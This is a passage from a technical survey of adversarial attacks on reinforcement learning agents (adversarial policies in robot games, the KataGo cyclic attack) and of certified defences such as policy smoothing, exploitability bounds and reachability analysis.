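The victim observes the true state, so $\hat s_t=s_t$ and the error $\lVert\hat s_t-s_t\rVert$ is zero in every norm. The per-step claim $\pi(\hat s_t)=\pi(s_t)$ therefore holds for any deterministic policy, good or bad. Increasing $\varepsilon$ only extends the claim to observations that the victim never receives. The claim includes neither $T$ nor $\mu$, so changing the norm or radius cannot make it account for the opponent's actions.

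The induction for fully certified episodes doesn't help either, because it requires the random draws to be the same as in the recording, and a new opponent's moves are new draws from the victim's perspective.

As with false observations, finding the worst attack on a fixed policy means solving an ordinary Markov decision process. Here, the attacker earns reward when the victim loses. The attacker can use standard reinforcement learning to search for an attack without access to the victim's network weights.

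### Humanoid robots that win without standing up

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) used this method in four simulated contests between two robots. The victims had trained for at least 680 million steps by self-play, which here means playing against older versions of their opponents. Each attacker trained for 20 million steps against one frozen victim.

In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker and reach a finish line. An ordinary blocker won 47 percent of episodes, while an attacker in the same role won 86 percent. The attacker never stood up. It lay on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

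In a sumo game between humanoid robots, a robot loses if it falls over, so the attacker knelt in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88 percent of episodes while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the attacker won 62 and 45 percent of episodes, less often than ordinary opponents did.

Gleave and colleagues then hid the blocker from the runner by replacing its position in the runner's observation with a constant.

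| Runner | Ordinary blocker wins | Attacker wins |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the blocker | 47% | 86% |
| Does not see the blocker | 78% | At most 1% |

The runner won 99 percent of episodes when it could not see the attacker. Hiding the attacker should have made the runner's results worse if the attacker had been winning by getting in the way, so the attack must have worked through what the runner saw. The runner that could not see the blocker also had action invariance for errors of any size in the blocker's position. This protected it from the attacker, but it lost far more often to an ordinary blocker, whose position it needed to know.

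The researchers also recorded the activations, the outputs of the units inside the victim's network. They fitted a statistical model to activations from games against an ordinary opponent and found that the attacker produced the least likely ones. An opponent that moved at random produced activations only slightly more likely, but it won less than 1 percent of games in the running and sumo contests. The attacker had therefore found the particular unfamiliar situations in which the victim acts badly, since unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the defeats.

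Attacks were much less successful in a sumo game between four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues suggest that this is because the attacker controls less of the observation, since 15 numbers describe the opponent's joints, compared with 24 for a humanoid. But a four-legged body is also harder to topple, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

Training the runner further against the attacker cut the attacker's win rate to about 10 percent. A runner that trained only against the attacker lost its ability to play against an ordinary blocker. Training against both worked better, though the ordinary blocker still won 57 percent of episodes, about ten percentage points more than before. New attackers trained against the retrained runners won at least as often as the first attacker had against the original runner. They did so by lying in the runner's way and tripping it. This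 suggests that the extra training fixed the original weakness but left the runner vulnerable to other attacks.

### The cyclic attack on KataGo

The humanoid robots were not especially skilled, so their weaknesses might have disappeared with better training. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) tested this possibility on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. In Go, two players take turns placing stones and capture each other's groups of stones by surrounding them.

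KataGo chooses each move by combining a neural network with a tree search, which tries out possible moves and replies. The number of visits measures how much it searches for each move. The researchers estimate that with 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

The attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so the attacker needed the network's outputs but not its weights. The first attacker won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search. It did so by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead. The researchers added a rule against such passes and trained a second attacker.

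The second attacker lures KataGo into building a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99 percent for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. The table shows results against KataGo without the added rule.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the attacker |
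|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

More search helped, but ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

The first row describes a real policy that could have a certificate at every step and still lose every game. Distinct Go positions differ by at least one stone, so when $\varepsilon$ is smaller than one stone, action invariance holds trivially at every move.

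People can carry out the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned it from the attacker's game records and played it without a computer's help. *Human games*, the team's collection of records, lists 14 wins in 15 games against a top KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage that would almost certainly let a human professional beat any opponent. The trained attacker won 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs that it had not trained against.

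### Defences and new attackers

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 percent of its training games from positions where a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a KataGo network using 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47 percent of 400 games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

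Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later versions of KataGo and tested two other defences, training new attackers against each. The first defence alternated between training the attacker and training the victim for nine rounds. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board through small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

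| Victim | Type of attack | Victim's visits per move | Won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds, last attacker in the series | Cyclic | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds, separately trained attacker | Cyclic | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

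In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot capture back because a rule forbids repeating an earlier position. This attack worked less well when KataGo searched more. The developers added positions from both December attackers to KataGo's training, but another cyclic attacker still beat the May 2024 network.

The nine rounds of training made attacks harder. The final victim usually beat all the earlier attackers if it used at least 16 visits, and the separately trained attacker's win rate fell from 81 percent at 512 visits to 4 percent at 4,096. The vision transformer's defeats show that the weakness is not limited to convolutional networks. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play, in which a program rarely encounters positions it would not create itself.

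They also found that defending against a known attack takes much less computation than finding one. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the victims. A faster way to find varied attacks would therefore make this defence more practical. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one candidate, MADRID, which searches for game situations that expose an agent's weaknesses without training an attacker.

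*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, published in 2025, describes a network that combines convolutional and transformer layers, which reduces the success rate of an existing attack program from 70.4 to 23.9 percent. In 2026 KataGo released transformer networks, and AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports that they play more strongly and misread complicated fights less often. Neither result shows how the new networks would perform against attackers trained specifically to beat them, and earlier defences failed against attackers trained that way.

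David Wu, KataGo's creator, calls the problem "still unsolved" from a research perspective in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an interview published in March 2026. The interview may have been recorded earlier, since the interviewer describes the original attack as a year or two old. Wu says KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but there are too many combinations of ring size, surrounding groups and other features for its training to cover.

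### A limit on what any opponent can gain

A guarantee against legal attacks has to cover every opponent policy $\mu$. Let $V(\pi,\mu)$ be the victim's expected return in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. The value of the game, $v^*$, is the highest expected return that any policy can secure against all opponents. A policy's exploitability measures how far it falls short of this:

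$$\mathrm{Expl}(\pi)=v^*-\min_\mu V(\pi,\mu).$$

A proof that the policy's exploitability is at most 0.05 would guarantee an expected return of at least $v^*-0.05$ against every opponent, including ones nobody has thought of.

If a win in Go counts as 1 and a loss as 0, there are no draws, and each player takes each colour half the time, then $v^*$ is 0.5. At 4,096 visits, KataGo won at most 2.7 percent of its games against the cyclic attacker, so its exploitability was at least about 0.47, close to the maximum of 0.5.

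As with observation attacks, the damage a successful attacker causes is only a lower bound on the worst-case damage. Training towards an equilibrium, as GRAD does, aims for low exploitability, but in a large game it does not prove that the final policy has low exploitability.

Computing exploitability exactly requires finding the best response to the victim. In a game that always ends, a computer can do this by working backwards from the final states, choosing the opponent's most harmful move at each state. This is easy in Kuhn poker, a simplified game with three cards, but unmanageable in Go, which has about $10^{172}$ possible positions. Even if the victim's replies are fixed, an opponent that chooses among 200 moves on each of 100 turns has about $10^{230}$ possible sequences.

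Tseng and colleagues propose a more practical measure, the amount of computation needed to train a winning attacker. For the victim of the nine-round defence, training the last attacker in the series took 26 percent of the computation used to train the victim, and training the separate attacker took less than 5 percent. These figures are upper bounds, since a better training method might produce a winning attacker with less computation.

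Low exploitability is also not the same as safety. Gleave and colleagues point out that even the best driving policy may be exploitable. If another driver is determined to cause a crash, a car may be unable to avoid it, and its worst-case return is then low under any policy. A useful guarantee for driving would therefore need to restrict what other drivers may do and specify which states count as unsafe.

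### What the provable defence assumes

Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, restrict the opponent through an attack budget $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. At each step, the attacker controls the other agent with probability $\lambda$, and otherwise that agent follows its usual policy $\hat\mu$. The victim therefore faces

$$\mu_\lambda=(1-\lambda)\hat\mu+\lambda\mu.$$

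With rewards between 0 and 1, the attack provably changes the victim's expected return by at most $2\lambda/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\lambda$ is the fraction of steps the attacker controls. At a discount factor of 0.99, this bound is $20{,}000\,\lambda$. Returns cannot exceed 100, so the bound is informative only if the attacker controls fewer than one step in 200.

A more direct argument gives a tighter limit. Until the attacker first takes control, the attacked game can follow the same course as the normal one, so the victim can lose only rewards from that step onwards. Averaging over when this happens gives a maximum loss of

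$$\frac{\lambda}{(1-\gamma)\bigl(1-\gamma(1-\lambda)\bigr)}.$$

If the attacker controls one step in 200, the victim loses at most about 33 of the possible 100.

Liu and colleagues' defence trains the victim and an attacker together. In the basic version, the attacker finds the most damaging response to the current victim, the victim takes one small learning step against that response, and the process repeats many times. In a version that needs less computation, the attacker also learns in small steps, but much faster than the victim. The researchers argue that ordinary adversarial training, in which both learn at the same speed, can fail to settle on any policy.

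They measure exploitability as the negative of the worst-case return, which ranks policies in the same order as the definition above. Their theorem guarantees that the average exploitability over the training run comes as close as desired to the lowest value any policy can achieve. The number of rounds required is polynomial in the number of states and actions, the effective length of the game ($1/(1-\gamma)$), and a quantity called the mismatch coefficient. The method then picks one of the policies from the run at random.

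This guarantee relies on strong assumptions:

- The policy is a table with separate probabilities for every state. The theorem does not cover neural networks, in which changing the action at one state can also change it at others.
- The number of states is small enough for the computation to finish. A polynomial in $10^{172}$ is far too large.
- The mismatch coefficient is finite, which requires the starting distribution to include the states that the relevant policies later reach. In Go, every game starts from an empty board, so the coefficient is infinite. A designer could start games from many different positions, but the guarantee would then concern the average result over those starts.
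- The attack budget and the other agent's usual policy match those used in training. Liu and colleagues leave several attackers with separate aims to future work.

The theorem also promises only the least exploitable policy, which may still be unsafe.

In Kuhn poker, a computer can find the most damaging response to a policy exactly, and the basic version of the defence produced the least exploitable policies. Liu and colleagues also tested the version that needs less computation on simulated sumo robots. New attackers did worse against victims trained this way than against victims trained by self-play or ordinary adversarial training. The sumo results are evidence that the method helps, but the victims used neural networks and the attackers were found by training rather than exact calculation, so the victims could be more exploitable than measured.

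### Rare opponents and weak opponents

The Go attackers lose to human amateurs, so a designer might reasonably ask whether they matter for a program that beats every strong player. The cyclic attack seems to be rare in ordinary play. KataGo appeared in 2019 and many players used it, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited the weakness before they did. According to a forum post by lightvector in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, KataGo's developer had already noticed the weakness in about 2020 or 2021 and found it in other programs.

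Rarity may also explain why the weakness exists. In a discussion of *Go has been un-solved*, KataGo's developer suggests that the network learned a simple method for judging whether a group can survive. This method would work in more than 99.9 percent of cases but fail for groups that form a ring, so training would do little to replace it with a better one.

The rarity of a failure is a good reason to worry less only when opponents do not choose their behaviour to cause it. Suppose one opponent in 10,000 happens to play the cyclic attack and wins 97 percent of the time. KataGo then loses about one game in 10,000 to the attack. But someone who wants to beat KataGo can use it in every game, however rarely other people do.

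The attacker loses to amateurs but beats KataGo, even though KataGo beats those same amateurs. A ranking based on results against ordinary opponents therefore cannot show that KataGo is vulnerable to the attacker.

Attacks also become easier to repeat once someone has found them. Training the cyclic attacker took about 2,200 GPU-days, roughly 14 percent of the compute used to train KataGo. Pelrine then learned the strategy from the game records alone, and other players have since used it against several programs.

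How much such attacks matter therefore depends on who shares the environment and what they want. People walking through a warehouse usually have no reason to make a robot fail, so data on their normal behavior is a reasonable basis for estimating its risk. But in financial trading, competitors can profit from a program's mistakes, and they can influence what it observes just by placing orders. A good record against past competitors is weak evidence of how the program would do against one that has studied it.

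## Statistical certificates for whole episodes

A proof built from per-step certificates cannot continue past the first uncertified step. Kumar and colleagues avoid this problem by adding random noise to everything the agent observes. They run the noisy agent many times without an attack and use these runs to calculate how much any attack that adds small errors to the observations could change the outcome. The method needs no model of the dynamics, and its guarantee holds even if the attack changes individual actions.

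### Noise on every observation

The method comes from image classification, where randomized smoothing runs a classifier on many noisy copies of an image. If the noise is large compared with the attacker's change, noisy copies of the original image look much like noisy copies of the altered one, so the classifier's average output cannot differ much between them. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) notes that the same reasoning applies to the average of any bounded function and treats the model as a black box.

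In policy smoothing, the agent acts on

$$s_t+\delta_t+z_t,$$

where $\delta_t$ is the attacker's error and $z_t$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every coordinate. The agent draws new noise at each step. It runs its network only once per decision, so smoothing adds almost no computation.

Before choosing $\delta_t$, the attacker may look at the current state and at all earlier states, actions and noisy readings. Its only limit is a budget $B$ for the whole episode:

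$$\sqrt{\sum_t\lVert\delta_t\rVert_2^2}\le B.$$

The $\ell_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of squared errors. In Pong, the attacker could use its whole budget when the ball reaches the paddle. If a sensor can be wrong by up to $\varepsilon$ at each of $T$ steps, a budget of $B=\varepsilon\sqrt T$ covers every sequence of errors.

### How the proof handles an adaptive attacker

Suppose an event that depends on a single noisy observation has probability $p$ without an attack, and an attacker then shifts the observation by a distance $B$. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests, identifies the event of probability $p$ whose probability falls most under this shift. It consists of the outcomes that the shift makes least likely relative to their original probability. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, these outcomes all lie on one side of a flat boundary,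 and their total probability falls to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-B/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function.

Over several steps, the attacker can watch how the agent reacts to one noisy reading and choose the next error accordingly. The attacked readings then no longer follow a shifted Gaussian distribution, so the standard proof fails. Kumar and colleagues prove an adaptive version of the lemma in three stages:

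1. They remove any randomness from the attacker. A random attacker is a mixture of deterministic ones, and at least one of these does as much damage as the mixture.
2. They compare how likely an episode is with and without the attack. Let $\eta_t=\delta_t+z_t$ be the total offset at step $t$. The environment and the policy respond to given offsets in the same way in both cases, so their probabilities cancel. The ratio of the two likelihoods is
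$$\exp\left(\sum_t\frac{2\,\eta_t\cdot\delta_t-\lVert\delta_t\rVert_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$
which does not contain the dynamics.
3. They move the attacker's spending towards the start of the episode. Gaussian noise is the same in every direction, so only the size of an error affects the worst case. An attacker that spends its remaining budget over two steps can therefore spend it all at the earlier one, with the same worst-case probability. Repeating this leaves an attacker that adds $B$ to the first coordinate of the first observation and then does nothing.

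That attacker makes a single shift, so the formula for one observation applies to the whole episode:

$$\Pr(\text{event under attack})\ge\Phi\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p)-B/\sigma\bigr).$$

The proof compares the real task with the worst possible one, in which a single early error decides the outcome, so it does not imply that early attacks do the most harm in real tasks. Kumar and colleagues describe such a worst-case task, which lasts one step. The policy chooses the right action only if the first coordinate of its noisy observation is below a cutoff. An attack on this task lowers the probability of success by exactly as much as the formula allows, so a better bound would have to use information about the particular task.

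### How the bound weakens with the horizon

Suppose a robot completes its episode safely with probability 0.99 when nobody attacks it, and the noise has $\sigma=0.2$. For an attack budget of $B=0.2$, the formula subtracts $B/\sigma=1$ from $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)\approx2.33$, so the probability of a safe episode is at least $\Phi(1.33)\approx0.91$. An attack within this budget can therefore raise the probability of an unsafe episode from 1 percent to at most 9 percent.

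If the attacker can instead add an error of 0.01 at each of 1,000 steps, the budget is $0.01\sqrt{1000}\approx0.32$. The term subtracted in the formula is then 1.58, and the guaranteed probability is about 0.77. The table shows the same calculation for other episode lengths.

| Steps | Budget $B$ | Guaranteed probability of a safe episode |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.97 |
| 400 | 0.20 | 0.91 |
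| 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.004 |

These figures hold if the robot is safe with probability 0.99 at every episode length. In practice, a longer episode usually gives the robot more chances to fail, even without an attack.

The budget grows only with the square root of the number of steps, so the joint calculation gives a much better bound than adding up a separate loss for each step. With this noise, one error of 0.01 can change the probability of an event by up to 0.02. Adding 0.02 per step makes the bound useless after 50 steps, while the joint calculation still guarantees a probability of one half after more than 2,000 steps.

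More noise would strengthen the guarantee if the robot could still succeed often enough. Keeping the guaranteed probability at 0.91 for 10,000 steps would require raising $\sigma$ from 0.2 to 1, with the robot still succeeding in 99 percent of episodes.

### Certifying safety instead of reward

The event in the theorem can be any yes-or-no function of the episode, and it can depend on the true states. An engineer can therefore replace "the total reward is above a threshold" with "the robot entered no unsafe state within $T$ steps". The resulting guarantee covers the whole trajectory, but it is probabilistic and relies on sampled runs instead of the function $f$. The theorem also covers policies with memory.

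Harmless changes of action do not weaken a statistical certificate for a whole episode. If an attacker can change the agent's moves in Pong while the ball is flying away, a proof that the agent's actions stay the same fails at each of those steps, but whether the agent wins depends only on how the round ends.

The engineer has to estimate $p$ from sampled runs. Cullen and colleagues explain that smoothing certificates for classifiers rely on such estimates and their confidence limits. If the robot completes 10,000 runs without entering an unsafe state, the engineer can conclude with 95 percent confidence that $p$ is at least 0.9997. With a budget equal to $\sigma$, the guaranteed probability of a safe episode under attack is then 0.9925, which still allows about 7 or 8 unsafe episodes per 1,000. A million safe runs with no failures would reduce this to about 0.2 per 1,000.

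### Results on games and control tasks

To bound the expected reward, Kumar and colleagues apply the theorem to the event "the total reward is above $x$" for every threshold $x$ and combine the results. They tested four tasks, with 10,000 episodes for each certificate and 95 percent confidence:

- CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole for up to 200 steps
- one round of Pong, which typically lasts about 100 steps
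- the Atari game Freeway, stopped after 250 steps
- Mountain Car, which has continuous actions and allows 999 steps to reach a goal.

At larger attack budgets, the smoothed agent's guaranteed average reward in Pong and CartPole exceeded the reward an ordinary agent earned under attack. The attack reserved its budget for steps where a wrong action would reduce reward the most, according to the agent's Q-values.

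The researchers also attacked the smoothed agents, which performed much better under attack than their certificates guaranteed. They could not tell whether the bound is loose for these tasks or the attack was weak. The attack targets the agent's average response to noise, but the agent acts on a single noisy reading that the attacker cannot predict.

The method failed on a full game of Pong, which continues until one player scores 21 goals. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to the bound, which must hold even for a worst-case task where one error can spoil all later rewards. In Pong, each round depends little on the one before, so a single error can do only limited damage. A proof that used this might give a better bound, but that bound would no longer apply to every environment.

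A round of Pong took up to 0.46 seconds to simulate, so sampling 10,000 rounds takes at most about 1.3 hours. A physical robot with one-minute episodes would have to run continuously for about a week to collect as many.

### CROP's percentile bound and its search

*CROP*, by Wu, Li and colleagues, certifies the total reward in two ways, both of which allow an $\ell_2$ error of up to $\varepsilon$ at every step.

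Global smoothing uses the same noisy policy as Kumar and colleagues' method. From 10,000 sampled episodes of $H$ steps, it computes a lower limit for the median reward under attack, which is the reward at percentile

$$p'=\Phi\bigl(-\varepsilon\sqrt H/\sigma\bigr)$$

of the episodes without an attack. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, $\sigma=0.2$ and 500 steps, $p'$ is about 0.13. The median reward under attack is therefore at least as high as the 13th percentile without one. If $\varepsilon\sqrt H$ exceeds about $3.4\,\sigma$, even the lowest of 10,000 rewards cannot serve as a limit with 95 percent confidence, and the method gives no result.

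A companion bound on the average reward is so loose that Wu, Li and colleagues see no practical use for it. In the same example, it subtracts 89 percent of the range of possible rewards.

They also state that global smoothing does not cover an attacker that adapts during the episode. However, applying Kumar and colleagues' theorem with $B=\varepsilon\sqrt H$ to the event "the reward is at most $x$" gives the same formula for the percentile bound against adaptive attackers.

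The second method is a search that follows every action an attacker could cause. It uses CROP's other smoothed policy, which averages Q-values and has a certified radius at each step. For each alternative action, the search computes how large an error would have to be before the agent might choose it. Suppose the second-best action requires an error of 0.006 and the third-best requires 0.02. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the search simulates the best two actions and then repeats the calculation at both resulting states. The certified bound is the lowest total reward among all the simulated episodes.

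This is the enumeration that a missing certificate makes necessary, and in the worst case it grows exponentially. The search can drop a branch early if rewards are never negative and the branch has already earned as much as the worst episode found so far. Even so, Wu, Li and colleagues had to use much shorter episodes than for global smoothing:

| Task | Steps, global smoothing | Steps, search |
|---|---|---|
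| Pong and Freeway | 500 | 200 |
| CartPole | 200 | 10 |
| Highway driving | 30 | 10 |

The search also requires a deterministic environment that the engineer can reset to earlier states, and its result holds for only one starting state. But when the search finishes, the bound can be exact. For some agents in Freeway, the certified reward equalled the reward under a gradient attack over a wide range of $\varepsilon$. The worst-case reward lies between these two values, so it was known exactly for that starting state. In Pong, the search gave useful bounds only for small errors and little noise.

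The confidence in a search result can be much lower than 95 percent. Each state at which an attack could change the action has a 5 percent chance of a wrong estimate, and Wu, Li and colleagues give the overall confidence as $0.95^N$ for $N$ such states, which is only 8 percent for 50 states. They expect $N$ to be small because real attackers can usually disturb only a few steps, although their certificate is meant to cover errors at every step. Allowing a smaller chance of a wrong estimate at each state would solve the problem. For 95 percent confidence over 1,000 estimates, the margin of error on each average Q-value would have to grow only from about 1.2 to 2.2 percent of the possible range.

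### ReCePS and the average reward

*ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) bounds the average reward without splitting it into thresholds. The bound covers every probability distribution over episodes that is within a certain distance of the normal one, and the attacker's budget sets that distance. The lowest average reward among these distributions is a lower bound on the attacked agent's average reward.

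This minimum is hard to compute directly, but an equivalent convex problem has only two unknowns. The method sets their values using 1,000 episodes, then computes the bound from 10,000 new episodes, with 99 percent confidence. Poorly chosen values loosen the bound but don't invalidate it.

In CartPole and Freeway, this gave higher guaranteed rewards than Kumar and colleagues' method, especially in Freeway and at larger budgets. The difference shrank as the noise increased. For CartPole, the computation took 0.016 seconds per budget instead of 0.039.

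Mu and colleagues argue that their bound is always at least as tight as Kumar and colleagues' bound, but with unlimited samples it could not be strictly tighter. If the reward in the one-step worst-case task falls steadily as the first coordinate of the noisy reading rises, the rewards can have any distribution, including the one measured in the real task. A shift of $B$ then lowers them to Kumar and colleagues' bound at every threshold at once. A method that uses only rewards from unattacked runs cannot distinguish this task from the real one, so it cannot guarantee more than that bound.

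The advantage in the experiments must therefore come from how the methods handle a limited number of samples or thresholds. With 10,000 runs and 99 percent confidence, one of the statistical tools that Kumar and colleagues use subtracts 0.016 from every estimated probability, which matters most for near-certain events. If the agent exceeded some reward in all 10,000 runs, a separate confidence limit for that event would guarantee a probability of 0.99 under a budget of $\sigma$, while the tool's common margin would guarantee only 0.87.

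ReCePS also covers two other budgets. The first limits the $\ell_1$ norm of the errors, which is the sum of their absolute values. This adds little with Gaussian noise, because Kumar and colleagues' bound already applies when the $\ell_2$ norm is limited, and the $\ell_2$ norm is never larger than the $\ell_1$ norm. The second limits how many of the agent's actions an attacker may replace. To obtain a guarantee for CartPole, Mu and colleagues made the policy choose the worse action with a fixed probability. The guarantee covers failures in carrying out an action, which noise on the observations does not address.

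### Average rewards and rare disasters

A policy can have a high average reward and still fail disastrously in rare episodes. In the collision task, reaching the goal earns 1 and a collision earns −0.25, so a policy with a guaranteed average of 0.9 can still collide in 8 percent of episodes ($0.92\cdot1-0.08\cdot0.25=0.9$).

*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, by Li, Panda and Xiang, replaces the average with a measure that gives bad outcomes more weight. For a total reward $G$ and a negative number $\beta$, it bounds

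$$\frac1\beta\ln\mathbb E\bigl[e^{\beta G}\bigr]\approx\mathbb E[G]+\frac\beta2\operatorname{Var}(G).$$

A more negative $\beta$ means more risk aversion. How much this helps depends on the scale of the rewards. With $\beta=-0.6$, the robot that collides in 8 percent of episodes gets a value of 0.86, only slightly below its average of 0.9. The event "no collision" is a more direct target for a designer who wants to limit collisions.

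The method extends ReCePS, and its certified bounds also hold with 99 percent confidence. Li, Panda and Xiang tested it on a simulated spacecraft landing ($\sigma=0.05$), CartPole ($\sigma=0.2$) and a machine maintenance problem ($\sigma=0.5$), with budgets of up to 1. They trained policies with different degrees of risk aversion and compared their certified bounds.

Training with some risk aversion generally raised the bounds, even for the ordinary average reward, and raised them most at large budgets. Too much risk aversion lowered them again. For the spacecraft, the bounds rose as the training value of $\beta$ went from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8.

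The maintenance problem suggests a reason. Repairing the machine costs 2, but waiting until it is almost worn out costs 5. A risk-averse policy repairs earlier, so it is more likely to make the same decision when a reading is slightly wrong. An extremely risk-averse policy repairs the machine too often.

The formula for $B$ suggests another reason for the large gains at large budgets. For the spacecraft, a budget of 0.25 is five times $\sigma$, and at that budget an event that normally has a probability of 0.99 is guaranteed a probability of only 0.004. The bound therefore depends almost entirely on the policy's lowest rewards, which risk-averse training is designed to raise.

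Li, Panda and Xiang assume that the attacker changes only the first observation. This assumption is safe for the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ budgets in their experiments, because Kumar and colleagues proved that spreading such a budget over the episode cannot worsen the worst case. But the paper presents its method for every $\ell_p$ norm with finite $p$, and the assumption is no longer safe above $p=2$. With an $\ell_4$ budget, an attacker that spreads its errors over 1,000 steps can reach an $\ell_2$ norm 5.6 times as large as one that uses its whole budget at the first step.

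### What the noise costs and what the samples cover

These certificates apply only to a policy run with the noise. In Ahmed's path-finding experiments, noise with $\sigma=0.10$ reduced the success rate without an attack to about 65 percent for every policy tested. From that starting point, the guaranteed success rate under an attack budget equal to $\sigma$ would be only 27 percent. Ahmed recommends running the policies without noise, which gives up the guarantee.

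The sampled runs must also come from the environment in which the agent will operate, with the same distribution of starting states. The navigation robot of He, Huang and colleagues had collision rates of 1.7 percent in simulation and 8 percent in physical trials. If a smoothed policy had the same rates, a budget equal to $\sigma$ would give a limit on collisions under attack of 13 percent in the simulator and 34 percent on the physical robot. An engineer who sampled only in the simulator would report the lower limit. For the same reason, a certificate computed from games against one opponent does not cover a new opponent.

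Finally, the certificates still cover only errors of limited size, and an $\ell_2$ budget is very restrictive for images. Zhang and colleagues' certificates allow every pixel to change by one grey level. In an image of 84 by 84 pixels, with brightness scaled from 0 to 1, that change has an $\ell_2$ norm of 0.33. Repeating it over 100 steps requires a budget of 3.3, so keeping $B/\sigma$ at 1 would take noise with a standard deviation more than three times the whole brightness range. A budget of 0.2 does allow an attacker to change one pixel by 51 grey levels in a single frame, which is far outside Zhang and colleagues' norm ball. But replacing a single uniformly mid-grey frame with a black one is a change with a norm of about 42.

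## Proofs over the closed loop and the dynamics model they trust

An engineer who knows the dynamics $f$ can prove safety without the sampled runs and added noise that policy smoothing uses. To do this, the engineer tracks all the states the robot could be in at each step and checks that none is unsafe.

### Following a set of states through an episode

Reachability analysis computes a reachable set for every step of the episode. One step of the calculation goes as follows:

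1. Take a set $X_t$ that contains every state the closed loop can be in at step $t$. At $t=0$, this is the set of starting states.
2. Enlarge it by the observation error $\varepsilon$, which gives every observation the policy could receive.
3. Bound the policy's actions over all these observations.
4. Push the states and actions through the dynamics and enclose all the results in a new set $X_{t+1}$.
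5. Check that $X_{t+1}$ contains no unsafe state, then start again with $X_{t+1}$.

If the check succeeds at every step up to $T$, it proves the trajectory-level claim for all starting states in $X_0$ and all sequences of errors within $\varepsilon$. A per-step certificate provides only the bound on the actions around one state. The "reachability verification" that He, Huang and colleagues applied to VIA also bounds the policy's outputs but does not propagate a set of states from one step to the next.

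Like bound propagation, the method is sound but incomplete, because the computed sets may include states that the robot can never reach.

### The link between state and action

Take again the robot that corrects one tenth of its observed sideways offset, with a sensor error of at most 0.05 metres:

$$x(t+1)=x(t)-0.1\,\bigl(x(t)+\delta(t)\bigr),\qquad |\delta(t)|\le0.05.$$

The robot starts anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1 metres, an interval of width 0.2. The observation then lies between −0.15 and 0.15, so the correction lies between −0.015 and 0.015. Adding the correction's interval to the state's gives a next state between −0.115 and 0.115. The width has grown to 0.23, even though the robot steers towards its path.

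This calculation includes the case where a robot at the right-hand edge of the interval steers as if it were at the left-hand edge, which no permitted error can cause. The case is included because the calculation treats the correction as independent of the state that produced it.

Rewriting the equation as $x(t+1)=0.9\,x(t)-0.1\,\delta(t)$ keeps the link. The next state then lies between −0.095 and 0.095. If $w_t$ is the width at step $t$, the two calculations give

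$$w_{t+1}=0.9\,w_t+0.01\quad\text{(link kept)},\qquad w_{t+1}=1.1\,w_t+0.01\quad\text{(link dropped)}.$$

| Step | Width with the link (m) | Width without the link (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.68 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 35.1 |

If the robot must stay within half a metre of its path, the calculation without the link fails at step 14, while the other succeeds for any number of steps. The drift recursion gives the same factor of 1.1 if we assume that every reaction of the policy is harmful.

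A neural policy has no formula as simple as $-0.1$ times the observation, but linear relaxation can enclose it between two straight lines. Suppose the verifier proves that the network's correction always lies within 0.002 metres of $-0.1$ times the observation. These bounds preserve most of the correction's dependence on the observation, and the width settles at 0.14 metres instead of 0.10.

Splitting the starting interval into pieces and analysing each one separately, a common remedy for loose bounds, helps little here because new errors enter at every step. Even from a single starting point, the calculation without the link gives a width of 11.6 metres after 50 steps.

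When the state has several coordinates, the dependence between them matters too. Suppose we enclose each reachable set in a box aligned with the axes, and the dynamics rotate the state by 45 degrees per step. A box around a square rotated by 45 degrees must be about 1.41 times as wide as the square. After eight steps, the true set is back where it started, but the box is 16 times too wide.

### Joining network bounds to control theory

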